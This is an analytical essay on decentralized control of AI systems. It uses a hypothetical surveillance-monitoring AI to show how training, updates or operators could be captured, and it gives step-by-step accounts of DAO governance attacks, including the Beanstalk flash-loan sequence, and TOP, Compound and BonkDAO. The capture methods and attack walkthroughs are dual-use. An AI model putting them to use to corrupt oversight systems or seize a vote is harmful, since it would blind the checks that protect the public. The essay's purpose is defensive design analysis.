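# Decentralized control of AI systems and the record of governance attacks on DAOs

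## How token voting works, and what capturing a protective AI would mean

Decentralized control of an AI system means dividing authority over it among many parties so that none of them can redirect it alone. Many of the mechanisms proposed for this come from blockchain projects, especially decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO is a group that keeps its funds and rules in programs on a blockchain and changes them by vote. The first one, called The DAO, lost $50 million to a hacker in 2016, before it had begun to operate. DAOs spread anyway, and *SoK*, a survey of attacks on them by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), cites an estimate that they hold more than $30 billion. DAOs also run several of the most popular financial services on blockchains.

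*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) found no real adoption of decentralized governance in the mainstream AI community. Judging whether such control would withstand a determined attacker therefore means looking at organizations that guard money and asking how far their experience applies to AI.

### A protective AI and its three points of capture

A protective AI is a system meant to guard people's rights or the checks on power. One example is an AI that monitors how a state uses surveillance. Police forces and intelligence agencies send it their access logs. It compares each search of a phone record or camera archive with the warrants that courts have issued, and it reports any search without a legal basis to a judge and a parliamentary committee. An agency that wanted to hide illegal searches would have a reason to seek control of this monitor. If one agency,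 company or coordinated group gained effective control of it, that would be single-party capture.

One way to capture a protective AI is through its training. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns from examples. Whoever chooses the examples can label one agency's warrantless searches as lawful, and the finished model would then fail to flag them. Outsiders would struggle to find the reason by inspecting the weights.

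Updates give an attacker another chance to corrupt the monitor. Laws and log formats change, so the monitor will need new versions for as long as it runs. Anyone who can approve a new version can replace an honest model with a dishonest one, however carefully the original team trained the first one.

The operators, who run the servers, feed in the logs and deliver the alerts, can also undermine the system without changing the model. An operator can leave out one agency's logs, hold back an alert until it no longer matters, or turn the machine off.

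*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that a monitor of this kind could matter more in the future than it would today. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments stay tied to their populations partly because they need people to work as clerks, soldiers and police and to pay taxes. A government cannot antagonize its security forces too far, because they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and individual officers can refuse orders. AI that carries out surveillance and does the work of soldiers and police would weaken both restraints. It might also let a state predict and shut down unrest before it puts pressure on officials. The evidence for this is historical and indirect. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so are freer to ignore them, but no state has yet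 automated its security forces to the degree the argument assumes.

The same reasoning applies to coups. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed officers to cooperate, and some might refuse or reveal the plot. With automated forces, the plotter needs control of the systems and far fewer people. Something else would then have to provide the refusal that used to come from human staff, and a protective AI is one candidate. Capturing that AI would do more damage than destroying it, because a judge would notice if the monitor's reports stopped, but a captured monitor would keep certifying every search as lawful.

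### The case for taking control away from any one party

Supporters of decentralized control worry about putting a single person in charge. They argue that if authority is spread across thousands of token holders, no minister or chief executive can order a change. Because proposals and votes are public, they say, a bad change cannot pass unnoticed, and because a program carries out the result, no official can ignore or alter it.

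Much of the public advocacy for decentralized AI comes from firms with a financial stake in it. Grayscale (2025) argued that blockchains can increase transparency and bring important decisions about AI "out from walled gardens and into public ownership". Its preferred example is Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for AI-related goods such as computing power and data storage. In *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving*, written for Grayscale, Moore (2025) compared the network with Bitcoin, where no individual can decide to censor a transaction, and called decentralized alternatives in AI "essential". Grayscale sells crypto investments, including a trust that gives wealthy investors exposure to TAO. Fortune (2025) reported that Barry Silbert, who launched Grayscale, was promoting Bittensor at a conference that same year. These interests don't make the argument wrong,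 but the comparison with Bitcoin is an analogy, and neither Grayscale text tests it against an attempt to take over a network.

An event in June 2026 supports the argument better than the analogy does. The US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came in a letter on 12 June that gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company complied by disabling both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

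Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The suspension lasted just over two weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that officials first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release.

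This is a nearly perfect example for supporters of decentralization, because one letter to one company, with no public reasons, took a service offline the same evening. But it concerns the operation of AI systems and has little bearing on their training or updates. The government stopped people from using the models, and nothing in these accounts indicates that it changed them. A vote of token holders would not have lifted a legal order from a US company that runs the servers. Decentralization helps here only if there are many operators under different governments. It also has a drawback, since if nobody can order a system to stop, nobody can stop it when it turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic itself acknowledged this when it wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process.

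### Tokens, fixed rules and key holders

A blockchain is a record that many computers share. Each keeps its own copy, and they add entries only by agreement. The record can also contain smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically when their conditions are met and can hold money. A blockchain is hard to shut down or censor because it keeps working even if hostile parties own some of the computers. However, every computer repeats every calculation, so Allen and colleagues judge large AI workloads inside a smart contract to be prohibitively demanding. Blockchains also do not keep data confidential by default, so they cannot be used to store police logs. The surveillance monitor would therefore run on ordinary servers, and the blockchain would hold the rules, the money and the votes.

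People who speak of "decentralized control" may have any of three arrangements in mind, and an attacker would approach each differently.

In token-holder voting, a DAO issues a governance token, a tradable digital asset that carries votes as a company share does. Holders vote on whether the monitor gets a new version, and an attacker can get the votes they need by buying tokens.

A blockchain can also enforce rules automatically, without anyone making a decision. For example, a contract might withhold an operator's payment until thirty days after the operator publishes a fingerprint of the model in use. An attacker cannot change the outcome by buying a majority of votes, because there is no vote. But the drafters cannot foresee every case, so they usually include a way to amend the contract, and attackers target whoever can amend it.

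The last arrangement is a federation of named key holders. For example, nine institutions (such as a supreme court, two universities and a press association) might each hold a cryptographic key to a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of holders sign. If the threshold is five, an attacker has to persuade, coerce or rob five of them. Because the holders are publicly known, they can be held accountable, but attackers also know whom to target.

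Real organizations mix these forms. A DAO can vote on most matters and let a multisig cancel dangerous decisions. Some DAOs have abandoned voting altogether after it failed.

DAOs attach votes to tokens instead of giving each person one vote because a blockchain shows only addresses, and anyone can create a thousand of them in minutes. Addresses that one person creates to pass for a crowd are called sybils. If each address had one vote, that person would have a thousand votes, whereas splitting a thousand tokens among a thousand addresses doesn't increase the number of token votes. Projects such as World, a blockchain identity system that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, try to establish that each account belongs to a different human being. But Allen and colleagues consider the existing defences against sybils imperfect, and such checks are hard to reconcile with the privacy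 that blockchain users expect. So DAOs mostly accept that token voting gives the most influence to whoever owns the most tokens.

Voting power also starts out uneven. DAOs commonly give some tokens to early users and allot others to the development team and early investors, after which the tokens trade freely. Most holders never follow the proposals, so many DAOs let them delegate, which means assigning their tokens' votes to another address, the delegate, while keeping the tokens. Some DAOs require delegation. In Compound and Uniswap, two large financial protocols, a token carries no vote until its owner delegates it, even if only to themselves. This makes an attack considerably cheaper, because the attacker doesn't have to outvote tokens that were never delegated.

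### One proposal from submission to execution

Suppose a DAO governs the surveillance monitor. It has issued 100 million tokens, each worth $1. Owners have delegated 20 million, and the other 80 million are idle in wallets and on exchanges. An attacker wants to install a version of the model that ignores one agency's searches. The table compares this hypothetical DAO's rules with those of Threshold, a real blockchain project that publishes its whole governance procedure.

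| Step | Invented DAO | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to submit a proposal | 1% of supply | 0.25% of supply |
| Delay before voting | 2 days | 2 days |
| Voting period | 5 days | 10 days |
| Quorum | 4% of supply, in favour | 1.5% of supply |
| Timelock | 2 days | 2 days |

Members usually discuss an idea on a forum or hold an informal poll before anyone submits a formal proposal. Feichtinger and colleagues note that these steps are often only convention, so an attacker can skip them. To submit a proposal, a member must hold a minimum number of votes, called the proposal threshold. In this example, the threshold is one million votes, which cost about $1 million to buy. A few DAOs also require a committee to vet each proposal, so an attacker would have to fool or win over the committee too.

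The attacker has to keep that million. Tally, which makes voting software for DAOs, describes common rules that let others cancel a proposal if its author's votes fall below the threshold before the process ends. The safeguard works only if somebody uses it. In November 2023, an attacker bought tokens of Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management protocol, proposed to give himself its funds, voted, and sold the tokens, all within about ten hours. Anyone could then have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did, and the remaining holders only narrowly voted it down.

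The next step is a two-day delay. It gives holders time to change their delegation, as Tally's *Compound Governor* explains, and it rules out flash loans, the cheapest source of votes. A flash loan lets someone with almost no money borrow a large number of tokens without collateral, but the borrower must repay it within a single blockchain transaction, so the tokens are gone by the time the delay ends. The attacker in the invented DAO therefore needs real capital, or collateral for an ordinary loan. He also needs the other holders not to react for two days.

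When the delay ends, the contract sets each voter's weight by taking a snapshot, a record of every balance at one fixed moment. The 80 million idle tokens count only if their owners delegated them in time. Tokens bought later do not count either, and this rule saved Indexed Finance when a second attacker arrived six days after the first. He had bought enough tokens to win the vote on his own proposal. But a day earlier the community had put forward a proposal that would have locked the funds away from everyone forever, and his tokens did not count in that vote because he had acquired them after it began. Facing the loss of all the funds, he withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome of the two attacks to luck and unorthodox proposals.

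The snapshot also has a drawback. Once it has fixed the voting weights, the attacker can sell all but the one million tokens he must keep and still cast all his votes. He bears the risk of a falling price for about two days, while loyal holders bear it throughout.

A majority of the votes cast decides the outcome. If every delegate votes against him, the attacker needs just over 20 million tokens, a fifth of what the DAO has issued. These would cost $20 million at the starting price, but more in practice because his buying drives the price up. If only half the delegated votes are cast, he needs half as many tokens. In a DAO without compulsory delegation, he would need more than half of all circulating tokens, here over 50 million, to be certain of winning, though he might gamble on a low turnout.

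An attacker could also pay for votes without buying tokens. Delegates are attractive targets because they may command millions of votes while owning few tokens, so they lose little when the token's price collapses. The risk to their reputation is the main deterrent, and the risk of prosecution may be another. Small holders can rationally sell their votes for very little, because a single small vote almost never decides anything. A service called Paladin Lending already rents out votes without collateral, although Feichtinger and colleagues found that it offered too few votes for an attack to succeed with those alone. Researchers have built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", which would buy votes in secret so that other members could not react, but none was known to be active in 2024.

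A proposal must also reach a quorum, the minimum number of votes for it to pass. The invented DAO requires four million votes in favour, the same share of supply that Compound required when Tally described its rules. Quorums are meant to stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone, but they offer less protection against a rich attacker because his own votes count towards the total. If nobody else votes that week, he needs to spend at least $4 million to reach the quorum. He might hold his votes back until the last minutes so that opponents notice too late to respond. To counter this, OpenZeppelin, which publishes widely used contract code, offers a module that keeps voting open for a further minimum period when a proposal reaches quorum late.

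After the vote, the proposal waits in a timelock, here for two days. The wait is meant to let people with money in the protocol withdraw it if they think the decision is malicious. The people whom the surveillance monitor protects have no deposit to withdraw, so the delay helps them only if someone can still cancel the proposal, such as a guardian (a person or small group given that power). The attacker then needs the guardian to be absent, deceived or complicit. The timelock is also a target. In OpenZeppelin's standard design, the timelock contract carries out the DAO's decisions and therefore holds its assets, so whoever controls it controls everything. Both attackers of Indexed Finance asked for control of the timelock.

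When a proposal is executed, the contract makes the change, automatically in some DAOs and when a trusted party schedules it in others. If the proposal moves funds, they are gone at that moment. A model on ordinary servers doesn't change until somebody loads the new version, and Allen and colleagues regard this gap in enforcement as substantial.

An ordinary thief profits only if the treasury is worth more than the votes needed to take it. Feichtinger and colleagues compared the two for 26 DAOs. Treasuries fairly often exceeded the value of the delegated tokens, but rarely did so once the researchers excluded the DAO's own token, which would probably lose value in an attack. This is some reassurance for a DAO that guards money, but much less for one that guards a surveillance monitor, because an agency that wants to blind the monitor is not seeking a profit. It can spend $20 million on tokens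 and let them become worthless afterwards.

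## Beanstalk, 2022: a majority borrowed for one transaction

The attacker in the invented example above needs millions of dollars of his own because the DAO fixes every voter's weight before voting starts. Beanstalk, a financial protocol on the Ethereum blockchain, had one procedure that counted votes when somebody used it. On 17 April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion, turned it into more than two thirds of Beanstalk's votes, emptied the protocol and repaid the loan in a single transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues call it the most prominent flash loan attack on a DAO.

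### How deposits became votes

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin called the Bean, a token meant to hold a price of one dollar. Most stablecoin issuers keep money or other assets in reserve, but Beanstalk relied on credit. It created new Beans when the price rose above a dollar, and when the price fell it borrowed Beans from users, promising to repay them with Beans it would create later. Benjamin Weintraub, Brendan Sanderson and Michael Montoya, who had met at the University of Chicago, launched Beanstalk in August 2021 under the pseudonym Publius.

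Users could deposit Beans, or shares in certain trading pools, in a part of the protocol called the Silo. Each pool held two or more tokens that traders swapped for one another. In return for their deposits, users received Stalk, and each unit of Stalk carried one vote. The supply of votes had no fixed limit, which made Beanstalk easier to take over than the invented DAO, where anyone who wants a majority must get tokens from their current owners. At Beanstalk, anyone could add dollar stablecoins to a pool, receive newly created shares and deposit those for new votes.

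A user with at least 0.1% of all Stalk could submit a Beanstalk Improvement Proposal (BIP). A BIP could contain any code, and once it passed, Beanstalk ran that code with full control over the deposits. In a public call on the day of the attack, the founders explained why they had given voters so much power. They said that the original design had not worked and that they could not tell in advance which changes it would need. More than a dozen BIPs had improved it since.

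Beanstalk had two functions for carrying out a BIP. gmhacker.eth compared the code of the two functions in *Hack Analysis*, written for Immunefi, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find bugs.

| | `commit` | `emergencyCommit` |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | After voting has closed | While voting is open, at least 24 hours after submission |
| Votes needed | A majority | Two thirds |
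| Votes counted | The total when voting closed | The total at the moment of the call |

With `commit`, nobody could add votes after voting closed, so voting and execution could not happen in the same transaction. A flash loan was useless because the borrower had to repay it before executing the proposal. With `emergencyCommit`, a user could deposit, vote and execute in one transaction, and a deposit made seconds earlier counted as much as one made months earlier.

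An emergency procedure is reasonable, because if a protocol holds other people's money and somebody finds a dangerous bug, waiting for the full voting period could be ruinous. The DAO that governs the surveillance monitor would probably want one too, for instance to replace a version of the model that an agency has learned to fool. The designers have to make sure that an attacker can't also use the procedure.

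### The attack in order

On 16 April, the attacker deposited about 212,000 Beans, worth roughly $212,000. This gave him enough Stalk to submit two proposals, BIP-18 and BIP-19.

Published accounts disagree about what the two proposals did. The security firm Halborn described both as malicious. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reported that the attacker had disguised the harmful proposal as a donation to Ukraine. The code supports a simpler account, in which BIP-18 transferred the deposits to the attacker and BIP-19 offered $250,000 worth of Beans to Ukraine's official donation address. When gmhacker.eth rebuilt the attack, executing proposal number 18 drained the protocol. The security firm PeckShield's step-by-step trace of the real transaction, reproduced in Rekt's *Beanstalk*, contains one call of `emergencyCommit`, for BIP-18. Much of the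 confusion probably arose because the attacker named the donation proposal "Bip18".

The trick also fooled the founders. They noticed both proposals, the first ever submitted without the development team's knowledge, and thought them strange. They could read the code of the donation proposal, and they assumed the other, BIP-18, was a duplicate. They could not read BIP-18's code because, according to Stephens in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, it pointed to an address that did not yet contain any.

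Just over 24 hours later, at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April, the attacker carried out the rest. By PeckShield's list, the transaction went as follows:

1. He borrowed 350 million DAI, 500 million USDC and 150 million USDT, three stablecoins worth about a dollar each, from the lending protocol Aave. He also borrowed about 32 million Beans and 11.6 million of another stablecoin, LUSD, from two exchanges.
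2. He put nearly all of this into two trading pools that contained Beans and received about 854 million pool shares.
3. He deposited the shares in the Silo and received Stalk for them.
4. He voted for BIP-18 and called `emergencyCommit`. Beanstalk ran the attacker's code, which sent him every pool share in the Silo, both his own and other people's, along with 36 million Beans.
5. He exchanged the pool shares for stablecoins and repaid the loans.
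6. He sent $250,000 to Ukraine out of the proceeds and converted the rest into 24,830 ether, Ethereum's own currency, then worth about $76 million.

He then moved the ether into Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's money to hide where it came from.

Stephens and Halborn both put his share of the vote at 79%, while the founders said 67% on the day, but either share was enough to pass the proposal.

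The attacker risked very little. If any step of an Ethereum transaction fails, the whole transaction is undone, so a mistake would have cost the attacker only the transaction fee. Lenders offer flash loans without collateral for the same reason. The attack also didn't require rare skill. gmhacker.eth's version, which borrowed only from Aave, was 257 lines long and made about $42 million when run on a copy of the blockchain.

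Beanstalk had a one-day delay, and its founders could have intervened during it, on 16 April. After the theft, they used their privileges as owners of the contract to pause the protocol and remove its governance code without a vote. But the delay came before the attacker had many votes, so anyone who looked at BIP-18 during those 24 hours saw an unreadable proposal with hardly any support. It passed as soon as it had enough support. Stephens recommends that a DAO refuse any proposal whose code is not yet on the blockchain. He adds that readable code can still hide a way to change its behaviour later, as an attack on Tornado Cash's own DAO showed in 2023.

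This problem would be harder for people voting on an AI system. If they approved a new model for the surveillance monitor before its developers had finished and published it, they would be voting on a description. Even published weights are much harder to check than 200 lines of contract code.

### Where the $182 million went

Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. On the call, the founders explained that the larger figure counts Beans at a dollar each, while the smaller one counts only the other assets the attacker got away with. They estimated the total supply at about 108 million Beans, which is close to the $106 million difference. The Bean lost 90% of its value immediately after the attack, so neither the 36 million Beans the attacker took nor the ones he left behind were worth much.

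Stephens gives another explanation, that the difference went to loan repayments, fees and trading losses. PeckShield's amounts don't support this. The borrowed money came back out of the Silo with the attacker's own pool shares, and the $900,000 Aave charged him for the $1 billion loan is less than 1% of the difference.

Beanstalk Farms, the development team, offered the attacker a bounty for returning 90% of the funds (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*).

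### Whether anyone had audited the flaw

The security firm Omniscia finished an audit of Beanstalk on 2 April, fifteen days before the attack. The firm reported 76 findings, and Beanstalk Farms (2022) announced that the team had dealt with all of them. In its audit summary, Omniscia (2022) judged the code to be of a very high standard, with no outstanding issues.

After the attack, Omniscia said the exploited code differed from the code it had audited. The founders rejected this, saying that `emergencyCommit` had been in the contract and the project's white paper since launch, and that the audit had covered everything up to BIP-7.

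On that narrow point the evidence favours the founders. Omniscia's summary describes an audit of the "complete stablecoin protocol implementation" and comments on the timing of incentives for BIPs, so its auditors had evidently looked at governance. But Omniscia also argued, as the founders themselves reported, that the attacker had used kinds of pool share that later BIPs had made eligible for deposit. These shares mattered because the attacker used them to turn a billion dollars of stablecoins into votes. The founders also said that the pools had grown sharply in the week before the attack, which put two thirds of the Stalk within reach. It seems that the counting rule was faulty from the start and that unaudited changes made it much easier to exploit.

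A second audit might also have missed the flaw. Stephens points out that every condition in `emergencyCommit` looks correct by itself. The proposal must be old enough, still open and past two thirds of the vote. To see the problem, an auditor has to ask who could meet the last condition for a few seconds, which is a question more about lending markets than about code. Feichtinger and colleagues found that audits concentrate on faults in the code, even though most real attacks on DAOs exploit human and economic weaknesses.

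### Relaunch under nine keys

Beanstalk reopened on 6 August 2022 without on-chain voting. In June its users had approved Beanstalk Farms' *BFP-73*, a proposal to transfer ownership of the contract from the founders to a multisig, with 15.6 million Stalk in favour and none against. At the relaunch, the multisig required five of nine signatures.

Stalk holders still vote under these rules, but on a website, and the result does not execute automatically. The website records each holder's Stalk when the proposal opens. A BIP passes if holders of more than half of all Stalk in existence support it, a much stricter test than a majority of the votes cast. There is still an emergency route, but it is slower. If holders of two thirds of all Stalk support a BIP after 24 hours, the signers may execute it early. Each signer is supposed to check the code first and publish a signed message confirming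 the check. The signers must follow the vote unless a flash loan or another attack has distorted it. In an emergency they can pause the protocol or make small repairs by agreement among themselves.

The multisig has considerable power in practice, although Beanstalk Farms wrote that it was "not intended to have decision making power". Only the signers can open a vote on a BIP, and according to Beanstalk's *BCM Dashboard* only they can upgrade the protocol. A borrowed majority can no longer take the deposits, but five signers acting together could. The founders hold one key, and the other eight signers are anonymous. Anonymity makes the signers harder to rob or bribe, but it also prevents outsiders from confirming that the nine keys belong to nine independent people. A parliament that had to rely on the surveillance monitor would be unlikely to accept that uncertainty.

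The project's documents describe the multisig as temporary. The developers expect future BIPs to remove governance entirely, after which nobody could change the protocol. That would end governance attacks on a finished financial program, but it would not work for the monitor, which will always need new versions.

### What a snapshot stops, and what it leaves open

Ethereum processes transactions in batches called blocks, about one every twelve seconds. A snapshot records balances at the end of a completed block. A flash loan begins and ends inside one block, so the borrower must return the tokens before any snapshot can record them. If `emergencyCommit` had used a snapshot from the time of the proposal, the attacker's borrowed billion dollars would have given him no votes, and he would have had only those from his 212,000 Beans.

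A majority in the invented DAO costs about $20 million to buy. At the 0.09% rate Aave charged the Beanstalk attacker, borrowing that many tokens for one transaction would cost $18,000, provided that lenders had enough to offer. An agency that wanted to blind the monitor could easily afford that fee, but because the DAO takes a snapshot, the agency would have to find the $20 million instead.

The DAO must use the same snapshot for everyone in a given vote. Stephens warns that if a system accepts more than one, an owner could vote from one address, move the tokens, and vote with them again from another address that appears in the later snapshot.

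A snapshot records who held tokens in one block, but not how long they had held them or whether they owned them. Someone with collateral can borrow tokens through an ordinary loan, keep them until the snapshot and return them right afterwards. The borrower pays interest only briefly and, unlike a buyer, loses nothing if the price collapses. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two suspected attempts from early 2022, both by the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. He apparently borrowed a large amount of MKR, the governance token of the lending project MakerDAO, to sway a vote, and returned it without voting after people noticed. A similar attempt at Compound failed days later. Attackers can also buy tokens and hold them for days, as happened at Compound in 2024 and BonkDAO in 2026.

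Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, propose to close this gap by taking many snapshots and giving each a weight. An address's voting power is then

$$p_d = w_0 t_d^0 + w_1 t_d^1 + \dots + w_m t_d^m$$

where $t_d^i$ is the number of tokens that address $d$ held at snapshot $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that snapshot. A DAO that worries about sudden purchases gives the older snapshots more weight. One of their examples has five snapshots with weights, from oldest to newest, of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The weights add up to 1.2, so somebody who held a million tokens throughout has 1.2 million votes. Somebody who held a million tokens only at the last snapshot has 100,000.

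In the invented DAO, the 20 million delegated tokens would carry 24 million votes if their owners had held them throughout. An attacker who arrived just before the last snapshot would need more than 240 million tokens to outvote them, and only 100 million exist. But an attacker who held tokens through all five snapshots would again need just over 20 million, so the protection depends on how much time the snapshots cover. Wango and colleagues suggest taking one at every block, so five would span about a minute. Covering a month at that rate would take around 216,000 snapshots, and storage grows with the number of snapshots multiplied by the number of addresses. A DAO could take them less often, but Wango and colleagues do not work out how often would be safe.

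Wango and colleagues report no test results; they argue from past attacks and leave experiments with real data to future work. They also describe Beanstalk's voting as snapshot-based, which its code contradicts, so the case is poor evidence that ordinary snapshots fail. Their proposal leaves the choice of weights to a community vote or a central third party, and that choice is a new target for capture. Another of their examples puts more weight on recent holdings to encourage trading. With those weights, the late arrival needs only 3.8 times as many tokens as a long-standing holder, compared with twelve times in the first example.

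Curve, an exchange for stablecoins, already uses a related method. Its users get votes only by locking up their tokens, for up to four years, and their voting power depends on the amount locked and the time remaining. Wango and colleagues found no record of a successful flash loan attack on Curve's governance, as expected, since a borrower can't repay a loan with locked tokens. Locking also prevents an attacker from selling as soon as the snapshot is over, so if his attack ruins the project, his own tokens become worthless while he still holds them. That would deter most thieves, but not an agency that isn't seeking profit.

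### Token of Power, 2026: no time to react

All these methods limit what people can do with votes they hold briefly. They don't stop someone who owns a majority, and the outcome then depends a good deal on whether anyone has time to respond. On 9 June 2026, the members of Token of Power (TOP), a small protocol for settling trades on Ethereum, had no time to respond.

Only 16,384 TOP tokens existed, and voting power was proportional to holdings. According to TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover*, the attacker withdrew about 664 ether from Tornado Cash and used it to buy a majority. TOP's governance had no timelock and allowed a member to submit a proposal, vote on it and execute it in one transaction, which the attacker did. The proposal created 10 billion new tokens for the attacker, who sold them into a trading pool for 944.2 ether, worth about $1.58 million, according to The Defiant's *Attacker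 Mints 10 Billion TOP Tokens Through Governance Takeover*. The people who had supplied ether to the pool bore the loss.

TRM Labs valued the attacker's original 664 ether at $2.7 million, which is inconsistent with a price of $1.58 million for 944.2 ether. At that price, the 664 ether was worth about $1.1 million. The attacker made a profit even if he spent all of it on tokens.

The Beanstalk attacker held his votes only until the loan ended. The TOP attacker bought his, and BeInCrypto's *$1.58 Million Vanishes in Minutes* reported that he held more than half of the supply before the final transaction. A snapshot from the previous block would therefore still have shown his majority. TRM Labs, which sells software for tracing crypto payments, suggests watching for buyers who build up a large share of a project's votes with money from a mixer. That would have given warning of the TOP attack,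 but a warning is of little use when the proposal becomes public and takes effect in the same block.

Rekt had named this remedy, a delay before execution, four years earlier in its account of Beanstalk. A two-day delay would not have changed the vote at TOP, since nobody could outvote the attacker, but people could have taken their ether out of the pool before he flooded it with new tokens.

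## Compound, 2024, and BonkDAO, 2026: majorities bought on the market

Token holders at Compound in July 2024 and at BonkDAO in July 2026 had days to read a hostile proposal and vote against it, whereas the members of Token of Power never saw theirs before it took effect. At both Compound and BonkDAO, a buyer had collected enough tokens, mostly on ordinary exchanges, to win the vote anyway.

### Compound's third vote

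Compound is a lending protocol on Ethereum, and COMP is its governance token. In 2024 a group of investors called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known only as Humpy, asked the DAO to put part of its treasury into a vault the group ran. Holders rejected the first two proposals. The third, for 499,000 COMP worth about $24 million, passed in late July by 682,191 votes to about 633,000.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, traced where the winning votes came from. Over four months, 29 wallets received about 564,000 COMP through four exchanges, mainly KuCoin and Bybit. They borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself, which lends COMP as it does other tokens. The total was more than 680,000 COMP, but people on Compound's forum suspected the group of holding only around 325,000, which would have been too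 few to reach the quorum of 400,000 votes in favour alone.

Turnout among opponents also fell with each proposal. Pahari and colleagues think that many holders expected the third proposal to fail like the first two and did not bother to vote. The running tally would have reassured them, because it showed only about 119,000 votes in favour for most of the voting period. The other 563,591 were cast in the last 34 minutes, the last of them eight minutes before voting closed.

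Some DAOs have rules against holding votes back like this. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches quorum late, much as OpenZeppelin's module does. This rule would have applied at Compound, because the group passed the 400,000-vote quorum in the last half hour. On the final day of voting, Lido, which runs a large staking service, accepts only votes against a proposal. Pahari and colleagues judge that either rule would probably have defeated the third proposal, because other voters would have had time to react.

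The extension applies only when quorum is reached late, however, so a buyer with 680,000 votes could cast 400,000 early and keep 280,000 for the last minutes. He would lose some of the surprise, but his late votes could still reverse the result without adding any time. Lido's rule prevents this by accepting only votes against a proposal at the end. If the surveillance monitor used that rule, though, an agency that had learned to fool the current version could wait until the final day and vote down its replacement.

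A third approach is to hide the tally. Illuvium, a gaming project, encrypts votes until voting ends, so people can't see that a proposal is trailing and decide not to vote. But they also can't see an attacker's votes as they arrive.

### Was it an attack?

There is a reasonable case that this was not an attack. The group bought most of its tokens on public exchanges, put up collateral for the rest, submitted its plan openly three times and won a majority of the votes cast. In a listed company, such an investor would be called an activist. The settlement also resembled one an activist might reach. Within days, Humpy cancelled the proposal in return for a plan to pay a share of Compound's reserves to holders who lock up their COMP. Those holders would benefit in proportion to the amount they locked up, although few had as much COMP as he did.

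The 29 wallets and the timing support the opposite view. The group controlled the votes of almost 7% of all COMP without other holders knowing. An investor who passed 5% of a listed American company would have had to disclose the stake. The money was also to go into a vault run by the people who cast the deciding votes.

Definitions don't resolve this. Feichtinger and colleagues call it an attack when someone uses tokens to pass a malicious proposal, which leaves open who decides what is malicious. Pahari and colleagues count an incident as a governance attack if different governance rules would have prevented it. Compound easily meets that test, but so might any unpopular result that better rules would have changed.

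A smart contract can't judge whether a proposal is malicious, so people start arguing about that after the vote. An agency could propose a version of the monitor that ignores the agency's searches and describe it as a fix for false alarms. Some token holders would believe this, and some of the engineers might too.

Compound's holders responded by voting to appoint a vetoer, who can cancel a proposal before it takes effect. Pahari and colleagues think the late votes and the hostility on the forum would have justified a vetoer in stopping the third proposal. They also think the group might not have tried if a vetoer had existed. In a case like this, the vetoer has to decide whether a majority is an attacker, which is the question the two sides disputed.

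### One per cent of the supply at BonkDAO

BONK is a dog-themed memecoin (a token that people trade largely as a joke) that runs on the Solana blockchain. Its DAO held a treasury of about 4.43 trillion BONK, worth about $22 million at a price of about $5 per million BONK.

On 30 June 2026 somebody submitted a proposal called "Sowellian BonkDAO". It promised a new model of governance and, according to Halborn, rewards for people who voted yes. According to Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M*, the proposal listed just two actions, one of which was to send 4,426,104,450,305 BONK to an address. Halborn says that the clause transferring the treasury to the attacker was hidden, although the transfer was on that list.

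The proposal needed a quorum of 1% of all BONK, which Rekt's *BonkDAO* gives as 879.95 billion votes. It reports 882.38 billion votes in favour and 0.71 billion against. One address cast almost all the votes in favour, and only six other wallets voted. Voting closed on 6 July, and the treasury was emptied in the same block.

Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) and Rekt both report that there was no timelock. BTC-ECHO wrote that a seven-day timelock had given the attacker time to prepare, but it probably meant the voting period. Estimates of the loss range from $19.3 million to $21.2 million, depending on the price used.

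The reported cost of the votes varies more. Lookonchain, which tracks large crypto transfers, put it at $4.4 million for 880 billion BONK, and Cryptoast's *BonkDAO ciblé par une attaque de gouvernance* repeated that figure. Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, counted $8 million, including tokens borrowed from lending protocols.

Borrowing can't explain the whole difference, because at $5 per million, 882 billion BONK was worth about $4.4 million whether the wallet bought it or borrowed it. At that price, $8 million would have been about 1.6 trillion BONK, so the wallet probably gathered more than it voted with. It began selling about an hour after the theft, and Rekt puts those sales at $5.3 million, also more than the votes were worth. The better figure for the price of the votes is $4.4 million.

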